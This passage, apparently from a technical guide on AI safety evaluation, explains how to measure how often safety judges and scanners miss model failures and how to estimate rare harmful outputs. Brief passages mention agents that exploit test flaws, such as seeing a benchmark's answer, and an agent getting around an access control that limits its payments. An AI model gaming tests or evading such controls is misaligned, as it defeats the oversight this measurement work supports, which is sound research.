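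Too much oversampling can also make an estimate less precise. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Its daily sample favours items with high scores from a risk model, which raised the share of violations in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. In a simulation, sampling in proportion to the risk score made the interval around the estimate 46% narrower. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

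Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimated a language model's accuracy from 200 human labels, with answers grouped by the model's stated confidence. Labelling the same number of answers in each group gave a typical error of 4.6 percentage points, because some groups were tiny. Labelling in proportion to group size gave an error of 2.5 points, almost as low as with the best possible allocation. The model's confidence was badly calibrated, but this didn't bias the estimates, since confidence only determined which answers people checked. Similarly, a poor judge score can make a sample of passed runs less efficient but cannot bias it, provided every run has a known chance of selection.

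Weighting can change the main result of a safety evaluation. *Lumen-bench* (2026), which tests language models that use software tools, had a person label 83 Portuguese responses that an AI judge had sorted into four classes. Weighting the human labels by each class's share of all 16,822 responses gave an estimate that 83% were harmful, with an interval of 69% to 93%, compared with the judge's 95%.

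### False alarms and precision

The same data give the false-alarm rate. The experts rejected 100 of the 200 flags. If the runs contain 140 failures, 9,860 are acceptable, and the false-alarm rate is 100/9,860, or about 1%. This figure is much more certain than recall because the number of acceptable runs stays near 9,800 whether the suite missed 5 failures or 144. Across that range, the false-alarm rate for this batch is between 1.01% and 1.03%.

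Precision depends on prevalence, so the 50% may not hold for other runs. A suite's scenarios are built to provoke failures, and ordinary use provokes far fewer. If prevalence were ten times lower, at 0.14%, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, 10,000 runs would include 14 failures. The suite would flag 10 of them and about 101 acceptable runs, for a precision of 10/111, or 9%.

Experts would now read 11 flagged runs instead of two for every real failure, and might conclude that the suite had got worse. A developer who makes the tested model safer will see the same decline in precision. Precision is useful for planning the reviewers' work, but the developer has to compare recall and the false-alarm rate to find out whether the suite itself has changed.

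### Setting the cut-off by review capacity

Many teams set the judge's cut-off based on how many runs people can read. The table extends Part B with invented counts for a stricter and a looser cut-off.

| Cut-off | Runs flagged | Real failures among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80 | 64 | 80% | 46% |
| Current | 200 | 100 | 50% | 71% |
| Loose | 400 | 120 | 30% | 86% |

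The choice between the cut-offs depends on how many failures the extra reading finds. Moving from the strict to the current cut-off adds 120 runs and 36 failures, or about three reads per failure. Moving from the current to the loose cut-off adds 200 runs and 20 failures, or ten reads per failure. If a read takes 15 minutes, finding each of those 20 failures takes two and a half hours on average, which is a short time for a serious failure but a long time for a trivial one.

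Experts need to spend some of their review time on passed runs. Otherwise the team couldn't estimate recall or tell how much of it a stricter cut-off would lose. Reviewers will find few failures this way, since only about one in 245 passed runs contains a failure at the current cut-off.

Setting the cut-off by review capacity can also lower recall just as failures become more common. If the next model fails twice as often, the suite will flag about 300 runs instead of 200. A team that can read only 200 will raise the cut-off and miss a larger share of the failures. The report should therefore include the number of runs that score above a fixed cut-off, even when nobody can read them all.

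### Scanners tested on benchmark transcripts

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) carried out a full review of this kind in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. Their scanners are AI models that read transcripts of agents taking tests and look for flaws in the tests, such as an answer left where the agent could find it. This is much the same task as looking for harmful behaviour, because both involve finding rare problems in long transcripts. Each scanner grades a transcript from 0 to 3 for one type of flaw, and a grade of 2 or more counts as a flag.

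The team developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, froze them, and had five people grade 742 transcripts from a held-out set. For each benchmark, they aimed to grade 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts, then weighted the results to represent the full set.

| Type of flaw | Transcripts graded | GPT-5.4: recall | GPT-5.4: precision | Claude Sonnet 4.6: recall | Claude Sonnet 4.6: precision |
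|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can see the answer | 333 | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Ambiguous answer format | 163 | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Answer is easy to guess | 79 | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Broken tools | 167 | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

A single recall figure for "the scanner" would have hidden most of this variation. GPT-5.4 caught nearly all the guessable tasks but only a quarter of the ambiguous formats. It flagged 14 of the 20 graded transcripts with ambiguous formats (70%), but weighting lowered its recall to 25% because each unflagged transcript that the graders read represented many others.

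Much of the low precision came from missing context. One benchmark leaves software packages uninstalled so that the agent has to install them, and GPT-5.4 often reported this as a broken tool. In another benchmark, agents talk to simulated customers, and GPT-5.4 treated facts that came up in the conversation as leaked answers. A safety judge that isn't told what the tested agent was allowed to do will make similar mistakes.

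Mohl and colleagues also compared a loose and a strict way of combining the scanners' grades. For visible answers, flagging a transcript when either scanner flagged it gave 75% recall and 37% precision. Averaging the two grades and rounding down gave 39% recall and 64% precision. The looser rule sends roughly three times as many transcripts to human readers.

The recall figures are uncertain because only transcripts with real flaws count towards recall, and the team found fewer of these than it wanted. It graded hundreds of transcripts, aiming for 100 with each type of flaw, but found between 10 and 62. Only ten had broken tools, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's recall on that type runs from 42% to 100%.

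### What graders see before they decide

The people who graded the held-out transcripts could see the scanners' output, which helped them spot some flaws that were hard or impossible to find without it. But a grader who has read a persuasive argument that a flaw exists is more likely to agree, and one who sees that the scanner found nothing may read less carefully. Both effects bring human grades closer to the scanner's and make its recall look higher than it is.

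The study contains some evidence that graders followed the scanners. The graders of the development set worked without the scanners' output. In seven of eight comparisons, the scanners agreed better with graders on the held-out set than on the development set, although performance normally falls on unfamiliar data. For ambiguous formats, GPT-5.4's agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.74 on a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect. The rise is a reason to treat the recall figures as optimistic, though it doesn't prove that graders followed the scanners, because the two sets contained different benchmarks.

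Other studies hide the judge's verdict. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), raters checked three AI judges without seeing the verdicts or the method that had produced each response. The researchers still used the verdicts to choose the responses, so that rare classes were well represented. A developer can get the benefits of both approaches by having experts grade blind, then showing them the judge's argument and recording whether they change their minds. The first grade should be used to measure recall, and the changes show what the experts had missed.

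### Planning reviews with an imperfect detector

The earlier formula for a clean result, in which 59 clean cases bound a rate below 5%, assumes that the reader recognises every failure. Mohl and colleagues plan for readers who don't. If a share *p* of runs contain a failure and the reader detects a share *s* of those, a random run produces a detected failure with probability *ps*. The chance that *n* runs produce none is (1 − *ps*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

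*n* = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − *ps*)

To bound the failure rate *p* below 5%, a reader who detects 80% of failures needs about 75 clean reviews, and one who detects 50% needs about 120. The paper assumes 80% detection for people and, to be cautious, 50% for scanners. If *s* is the share of failures a reader detects and *ps* is small, the number of clean reviews needed, *n*, is roughly 3/(*ps*), so halving *s* doubles the number of reviews.

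The formula assumes that *s* is known and that someone checks every apparent failure, so that false alarms don't spoil a clean result. The lower end of the interval for the broken-tool scanner's detection rate is 42%. At that rate, a bound of 5% takes about 142 transcripts, compared with 59 if the scanner detects every flaw. A cautious developer would plan with the lower figure for *s*. To bound the failure rate at one run per thousand, even a reader who detects 80% of failures needs about 3,700 clean reviews, which is more than random review can usually supply.

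### Correcting a measured failure rate

Once the developer knows the suite's error rates, it can use them to correct the failure rate that the suite reports on new runs. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening. Let *q* be the share of runs that the suite flags, *θ* the true share that contain a failure, *s* recall and *c* specificity, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. In these symbols, the earlier formula for the share of runs flagged is

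*q* = *sθ* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*q* + *c* − 1)/(*s* + *c* − 1)

The table applies this to a suite that flags 2% of runs and has a recall of 71%.

| Specificity | Corrected failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.8% |
| 0.99 | 1.4% |
| 0.98 | 0% |

With a specificity of 0.98, false alarms alone would account for every flag, whereas with a specificity of 1.00 every flag would be a real failure. A difference this small is hard to measure. If the suite flags 5 of 500 runs that experts know to be acceptable, the 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.3% to 2.3%, and the corrected failure rate could be anything from zero to 2.4%.

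Dobi and colleagues point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Pinterest reports the measured rate uncorrected when false alarms are negligible, and corrects it once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In Part B, the false-alarm rate is half of the measured rate, so the correction is essential.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. Its width depends on the number of runs that the suite scores, the number of known failures used to estimate recall, and the number of known acceptable runs used to estimate specificity. The error from all three is divided by recall plus specificity minus one (*s* + *c* − 1), so the interval becomes very wide if the judge is close to guessing. Scoring more runs reduces only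 the first source of error. In simulations with a recall of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the corrected intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the judge's raw rate almost never did.

### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the measured failure rate without estimating recall or specificity. Experts label a random sample of the runs. The developer subtracts the suite's failure rate on that sample from the experts' rate, then adds the difference to the suite's rate for all runs. Suppose the suite flags 2% of all runs. In a random sample of 500, it flags 10 (2%), and experts find failures in 7 (1.4%). The suite's rate is 0.6 percentage points too high on the sample, so the estimate for all runs is 2% − 0.6%, or 1.4%. A refined version, PPI++, gives the suite's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

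Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the prediction-powered estimate is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen estimate in large samples unless the judge is perfect. They compared the methods on 414 to 494 human votes between pairs of chatbots, using a tenth of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++, a prediction-powered method, were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. Those from Rogan–Gladen were almost useless, at 76 to 96 points wide. The judges were weak, so a good safety judge would narrow the gap between the two methods.

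Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because developers often label one set of runs and reuse the labels for later batches. If failures are rarer in the new batch, the average difference between the experts' labels and the suite's also changes, which biases prediction-powered inference. Rogan–Gladen remains accurate as long as the judge's recall and specificity stay the same. The two papers' recommendations therefore apply to different cases. Prediction-powered inference is better when there are fresh expert labels from the batch being estimated, but if there are only old labels, Rogan–Gladen is the only one of the two methods that may be accurate.

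Even that chance depends on the judge having the same error rates on every model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two language models answering exam questions. One judge's recall plus specificity minus one (1 for a perfect judge, 0 for guessing) was 0.38 on one model's biology answers and 0.09 on the other's. In such a case, applying the judge's error rates on one model to both can make the better model seem clearly worse.

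The same thing could happen with a safety suite. Suppose a new model fails in 2.8% of runs, twice as often as the old one, but its failures are subtler and the suite catches only half of them. The suite would flag about 2.4% of the new model's runs, and correcting that figure with the old recall of 71% would give an estimated failure rate of 1.9%. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates on each model before sharing them across models, which uses up much of the saving from reuse.

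Reviewing a random sample of runs directly may take fewer human labels than correcting the judge. Choi and colleagues compared the number of labels each method needs to estimate accuracy. Using a judge saved labels in only 6 of 56 pairings of models on one set of text questions, and in none on a set of questions with images. One judge that was right 84% of the time still needed four times as many labels as direct review. By their formula, using the judge to estimate the failure rate for the suite in Part B would take about 1.6 times as many labels as direct review.

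The suite is more useful for deciding which runs people read. In Part B, experts read all 200 flagged runs and 490 passed ones, 690 in total. If the runs had been chosen without regard to the suite's verdict, experts would have had to read about 1,700 to estimate the failure rate equally precisely.

### Errors in the expert labels

All these calculations assume that the experts are correct. Small expert error rates matter most among passed runs, where real failures are scarce. An expert who wrongly sees a failure in 0.4% of acceptable runs would report about two failures in 490 runs. The experts found only two in Part B, so both could be errors, and the suite might have missed no real failures.

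Failures that the experts overlook bias the recall estimate only if the experts miss a different share of them in flagged runs than in passed runs. Suppose the experts' labels give 100 caught failures and 40 missed ones, for a recall of 71%. If the experts overlook a fifth of the failures in both groups, the true counts are 125 and 50, and recall is still 71%. But the failures that the judge misses are probably subtler, so people will overlook them more often. If the experts overlook a tenth of the failures in flagged runs and half of those in passed runs, the true counts are 111 and 80, and recall is 58%.

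The usual safeguard is for two experts to read each run independently and then settle their disagreements by discussion or with a third expert. If each misses 20% of failures, independently of the other, both will miss only 4%. Having the second expert read only the runs that the first called failures takes less time, but it repeats verification bias among the experts, because it removes the first expert's false alarms and leaves the misses uncorrected.

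Agreement figures can make this process look more reliable than it is. The two reviewers in Li and colleagues' study agreed on 592 of 600 excluded records, or 98.7%. They disagreed on the other eight and finally counted only four positives, so the result depended heavily on how they settled the disputes. Each changed verdict would have moved the estimated number of wrongly excluded reports by about 11. A report should therefore state how many failures were in dispute and how recall would change if the reviewers had settled them the other way.

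Another option is to take a majority vote among reviewers. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest checks its AI labels against the majority of three human labels. If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The gain is smaller when some runs are hard for everyone, because reviewers then tend to be wrong on the same runs.

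Latent-class models go further and treat the truth as unknown. In 1980 the statisticians Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed that two imperfect tests can reveal each other's error rates if both are applied to two populations. For a safety suite, the two tests could be the suite and an expert who reads blind, and the populations could be runs from two models. If *θ* is the prevalence in one population, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two recalls and *f*₁ and *f*₂ the two false-alarm rates, the share of runs that both tests flag is

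*θs*₁*s*₂ + (1 − *θ*)*f*₁*f*₂

Similar equations describe the runs that only one test flags, so each population gives three independent equations. Two populations give six, enough to solve for the six unknowns: two prevalences, two recalls and two false-alarm rates. One population would give only three equations for five unknowns.

The method rests on three assumptions. Prevalence must differ between the two populations, since otherwise the second adds no information. Each test must have the same recall and false-alarm rate in both populations, which Fiedler's results make doubtful for AI judges. Among runs with the same true state, the tests must make errors independently. Subtle failures that both the suite and the expert tend to miss violate this last assumption. The model then counts many of these failures as acceptable runs and overestimates both recalls, for the same reason that capture–recapture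 underestimates the total when some failures are hard for everyone to find.

The problem won't show up in the data, because six unknowns can usually be adjusted to fit six equations whether or not the assumptions hold. A third test that works differently, such as a check of the files an agent actually changed, would provide extra equations for testing those assumptions.

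## Estimating how often rare and severe failures occur

Severe failures can be scarce in two ways. A reference list may contain few distinct ones, such as the six critical failures in the invented example, which makes the recall estimate for them very uncertain. A severe failure may also occur in so few runs that even a large test never produces it, and better judges or more reviewers can't find a failure that didn't occur. If a failure occurs once in a million runs, the invented suite's 10,000 runs have a 1% chance of producing it, but a service handling a million requests a day will produce it about once a day.

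### The cost of plain sampling

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to run the model on the kind of requests it will receive and count the failures. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million runs with no detected failures, assuming the detector recognises every failure. If the detector recognises only half of them, the number rises to about six million.

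False alarms add to the experts' work. The suite in Part B wrongly flags about 1% of acceptable runs, so three million such runs would produce about 30,000 flags. At 15 minutes per flag, experts would need about 7,500 hours to confirm that none was a real failure.

Estimating a rate takes many more failures than ruling one out. If a failure has rate *p*, the standard error of the estimate from *n* runs, as a share of the rate itself, is

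√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

Since *np* is the expected number of failures, an error of 10% requires about 100 of them. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means a million runs.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled on this scale in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, giving five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when each model gave only its most likely answer, as each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. But after 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. This larger test took over three million answers per model, yet it could barely detect a harmful-answer rate of 1 in 10,000 for any single request.

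Expected harm depends on the cost of each failure as well as the failure rate, so it can be high even when failures are very rare. A failure that occurs once in a million runs and costs $100 million does as much damage on average as one that occurs once in a hundred runs and costs $10,000. No number of runs without a failure can put an upper limit on expected harm unless the cost of a failure has a known upper limit.

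### Why testing alone cannot certify very low rates

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants have long faced this problem. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the best-known requirement, that a system on a civil aircraft fail catastrophically less than once per billion hours of operation. They consider this reasonable because, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and that system is only one of many on board.

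They then ask what a tester could conclude from the best possible result, a test of *t*₀ hours without a failure. If the tester starts with no relevant knowledge, the chance that the next *t* hours will also be free of failures is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

A tester who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore has to test for a billion hours, or 114,000 years. The same formula applies to runs. A million clean runs give even odds that the next million will be clean, but only about a 0.1% chance that the next billion will be.

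Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in 1993 in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for over a million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take 114 years to produce one.

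Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the most common faults appear first and the rest take ever longer to find. In one set of test records Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time at the 40th failure was 22 times the program's average time between failures at that point. At the 130th failure, it was 70 times the average at that point.

Part of this difficulty doesn't apply to language models. Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that receive few inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try ten a second, a test that would take a million years at the normal rate of use takes about 16 days. A developer can likewise run thousands of copies of a language model at once, and so test it on requests much faster than users would send them.

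Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. But they argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test environment matches real use and whether the program that checks the results is correct. In a safety suite, that program is usually the judge model, and if it cannot recognise the failure in question, even three million clean verdicts are little evidence that the failure is rare.

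### What prior evidence and design can add

Testing doesn't have to support a claim about rare failures on its own. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) notes that aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is a target for the overall safety argument, not something anyone measures before the aircraft flies. According to the paper, AI developers probably can't make an equivalent argument yet, because they lack historical failure rates, systems that behave stably over time and a manageable list of ways to fail.

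Conservative Bayesian inference is a cautious way to combine such evidence with testing. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method assumes the least favourable prior distribution that fits it. Suppose the developer is 90% sure, before testing, that a failure's rate is at most one in ten million, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below one in a million. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly one in ten million if the developer is right and just above one in a million if not. After *n* clean runs, the probability that the claim is true is then about

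0.9*e*^(−*n*/10,000,000) / (0.9*e*^(−*n*/10,000,000) + 0.1*e*^(−*n*/1,000,000))

Confidence reaches 95% after about 830,000 runs without a failure. A developer who was only 50% sure at the start would need 3.3 million, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the number of runs below what the rule of three requires.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extend this approach to tests whose results may depend on each other, with examples from nuclear plants and self-driving cars. They find that unless an assessor starts with a certain level of confidence in the system, even good results will eventually reduce that confidence. In some cases, a perfect record supports the system less than a record with a few failures would, since a perfect record could also come from thousands of near-copies of one easy test. Salako (2025), in *Conservative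 Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, works out the corresponding worst-case probability that software will keep running without failure.

Justifying the 90% is harder. A developer might point to ten earlier models built in the same way. If all ten met the target and nothing else is known, a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use gives an expected chance of 11/12, or 92%, that the next one will too. But the developer would first have to show that each of the ten met the target and that the new model is like them. New capabilities make that similarity doubtful. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, though far weaker than some uses require. Later writers credited them with a fixed limit of about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, which they rejected in 2011. In their view, the limit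 depends on the system, its purpose and the evidence available.

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) combines mathematical proof with sampling. In one example, a fault in a safety monitor can occur only for inputs of 50 or more, which make up about 0.6% of normal use. A solver proves that the program handles all other inputs safely, so the tester samples only from the 0.6%, where each run is 176 times as informative. On programs whose rare failures are similarly concentrated, the tool needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

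The tool requires deterministic programs with simple arithmetic, so it can't analyse a large language model. The ordinary software around the model may be easier to analyse. Suppose an access control lets an agent make payments in only one session in 1,000. To show that harmful payments occur in fewer than one session in a million, the developer needs to show that they occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the sessions with access. This takes about 3,000 test runs without a harmful payment, instead of three million. The argument fails if the agent can get around the control, or if the test sessions differ from the real sessions in which it can pay.

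### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by drawing from a distribution in which failures are common, then correcting for the change. In Angell and colleagues' version, the answers come from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. If the original gives answer *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the copy gives it with probability *q*(*x*), each harmful answer from the copy gets the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). With *h*(*x*) equal to 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from *k* answers is

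(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*xᵢ*) *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)

Suppose the original answers a certain request harmfully once in 10,000 tries and the copy does so 20% of the time. If the copy is 2,000 times as likely to give each harmful answer, each one counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. Among 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be harmful, so the estimated failure rate is 100/2,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 9% of that estimate. Five hundred answers from the original would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

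Angell and colleagues report estimating probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Across their tests, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They used a tenth of the requests to choose the copy's settings, aiming for harmful answers that resembled the original's. A stronger modification makes harmful answers more common but less like the original's, which makes the weights more uneven and the estimate noisier.

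The evidence is weaker at the low end of that range. The comparison figures came from 10,000 plain samples per request, which contain only one harmful answer on average when the true rate is 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a set of 10,000 contains no harmful answers 37% of the time, and the team left out requests for which this happened. Some of the team's estimates are as low as five in a trillion, and plain sampling can't check those.

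False alarms inflate any estimate that relies on a judge, including this one. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, the estimate will be about 11 in 10,000, and drawing more samples won't correct it.

### Precise estimates that are wrong

Importance sampling is unbiased if the modified copy of the model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. The estimate is then right on average over many repeats, but any one estimate can still be badly wrong, for example if the modification makes one kind of harmful answer much more common and another kind rarer.

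| Kind of harmful answer | Rate in the original | Rate in the copy | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made more common | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 1/2,000 |
| Made rarer | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 90 |

The true rate is 10 in 10,000. But 99.5% of the time, 500 answers from the copy will contain none of the rarer kind, and the estimate will be about 1 in 10,000. Its standard error will still appear to be 9% of the estimate, because all the observed weights are equal. In the other 0.5% of cases, a single answer with a weight of 90 will raise the estimate to 18%. Repeating the procedure ten times will give ten similar, wrong estimates 95% of the time. If the copy could never produce the rarer kind, even the average over endless repeats would be wrong.

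One safeguard is to draw some of the answers from the original model. If half come from it, no weight can exceed 2, which prevents the jump to 18%. The missing failures would probably still be missed, because 500 answers would contain none of them about 80% of the time.

Angell and colleagues instead blend the two models at each token (a word or part of a word). This ensures the copy can produce everything the original can, but the weights can still grow very large over a long answer because the ratios for each token are multiplied together. Switching to the original model partway through limits this growth, since the product then stops changing.

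Developers can also apply importance sampling to inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a procedure that uses a small number of runs to identify which inputs a model tends to get wrong, then samples those inputs more often. The paper reports that the failure rates estimated this way differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models with over 99.9% accuracy.

Reweighted samples can support a guaranteed bound under stricter conditions. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* extends its bound on unseen failures to tests that choose some tasks more often than users would. The developer must know each task's probability in both the test and deployment, and the ratio between the two must stay below a fixed limit *B*. Drawing a share 1/*B* of the tasks from the deployment distribution keeps the ratio within this limit. Developers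 can know the test probabilities because they choose the tasks, but they rarely know the deployment probabilities exactly.

The estimates also depend heavily on a request's exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around safeguards. The estimated probability of harm often changed by several orders of magnitude, in one case rising from about one in a million to 19%. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to a failure's rate in deployment, which depends on how often users choose each wording.

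### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Another family of methods finds rare failures through a series of more common events. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, so it needs no modified copy. While the model writes its answers, the method periodically uses the model's internal activity to identify the unfinished answers that seem most likely to end in the failure, and shifts effort towards them. Weights track how much probability each unfinished answer represents.

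Subset simulation, which engineers developed to estimate the chance that a structure will fail, applies the same idea to prompts. If *F* is the rare failure and *F*₁, *F*₂ and so on are progressively more severe events that lead up to it, then

P(*F*) = P(*F*₁) × P(*F*₂ given *F*₁) × … × P(*F* given the last step)

In September 2026, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues used this to estimate how often models write extremely long or repetitive answers (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*). Their method needs only prompts and answers, so it works on commercial models.

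In one test, the team estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce at least 6,000 tokens. Of the answers to 1,000 random prompts, the longest tenth had at least 492 tokens. The method kept those 100 prompts and made small random changes to them to create 900 more, rejecting any change that brought the answer below 492 tokens. It then repeated this step twice, using the longest tenth of each new set, which raised the minimum to 1,022 tokens and then to 2,243. In the final set, about 23% of the answers reached 6,000 tokens. The estimate was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or 2.3 in 10,000, from 3,700 runs. At that rate, 3,700 random prompts would produce fewer than one such answer on average.

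Each further factor of ten requires only 900 more runs, so an estimate near one in a million would take about 5,500, but its accuracy is unknown. Eshra and colleagues compared their method with plain sampling in four cases, and the averages of five repeats agreed with plain sampling. They don't claim the method is accurate for much rarer events. The estimates from as few as 200 runs mentioned in the abstract were for behaviour that appeared in at least a tenth of the answers, and plain sampling works well for behaviour that common.

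The method needs a severity score that rises gradually, as the length of an answer does. An agent that works normally until it deletes a database may show no intermediate signs. All the normal runs would then have the same score, so the method could not pick out the worst tenth to keep. It can also miss failures triggered by prompts very different from the 100 kept in the first step, much as importance sampling misses failures that the modified copy rarely produces.

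The estimates also depend on where the prompts come from. Eshra and colleagues generated theirs from the vocabulary of a small language model, because the method needs a precisely defined distribution. Replacing one small model with another changed some estimates by as much as a factor of 100. For Qwen3.8-27B, the estimated rate of extreme repetition was 5% with one small model and 0.09% with the other. The team therefore presents its results as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

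Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested much rarer events, with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They used tiny models with one to four layers and a simple event, the model choosing one particular token, so that they could know the true rates. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that triggered the event, so it gave an estimate of zero. Their method instead split the event into steps within the model's internal activity. It usually beat the best existing method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. The existing method tended to overestimate, which made it the better choice when underestimates mattered much more than overestimates, as they do for severe failures.

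### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

The methods so far estimate a rate for a given request or set of requests. Extreme-value forecasting uses such estimates to predict how bad the worst request will be among many more than the developer can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, begin by estimating each test query's failure probability *p*, then convert it to a score:

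*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*)

For many distributions, the highest values follow a predictable pattern as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above *ψ* falls along a straight line:

ln(share above *ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*

They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. To forecast the riskiest of *n* queries, they find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/*n* and convert that score back to a probability.

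In effect, the size of the exponent of the highest failure probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the fitted line gives 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast relies on it shrinking by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

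| Number of queries | Failure probability of the riskiest query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Fitted to tests |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Fitted to tests |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Small errors in the fit grow with the length of the forecast. If the value for 1,000 queries were 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about 1 in 370 instead of 1 in 60.

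Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. In their main test, on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This rose to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

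The team also forecast the chance of at least one failure across up to 500,000 queries when each query gets a single answer. Forecasts based on 1,000 test queries were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without sampling. In a smaller test, the team sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the riskiest query's failure probability would exceed 50%.

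All the forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, and their forecasts have no error margins. They also did not test the method on millions or billions of queries, where it would be most useful.

Angell and colleagues combined importance sampling with a related forecast. They estimated the risk for 30% of their reworded requests and used those estimates to predict the worst case among the other 70%, with good accuracy. This was an easier test, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and the random split would usually have put versions of the same request in both groups.

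### Access, assumptions and guarantees

The methods differ in what the developer needs to see of the model and in what their results mean.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Answers only | Independent runs that match deployment | Guaranteed bound |
| Sampling plus prior or design evidence | Answers and records of how the system works | The other evidence is sound | Bound that depends on that evidence |
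| Importance sampling over answers | Model weights | The modified copy produces every important kind of failure often enough | Estimate |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | The model's internal activity | Early signs show which answers will fail | Estimate |
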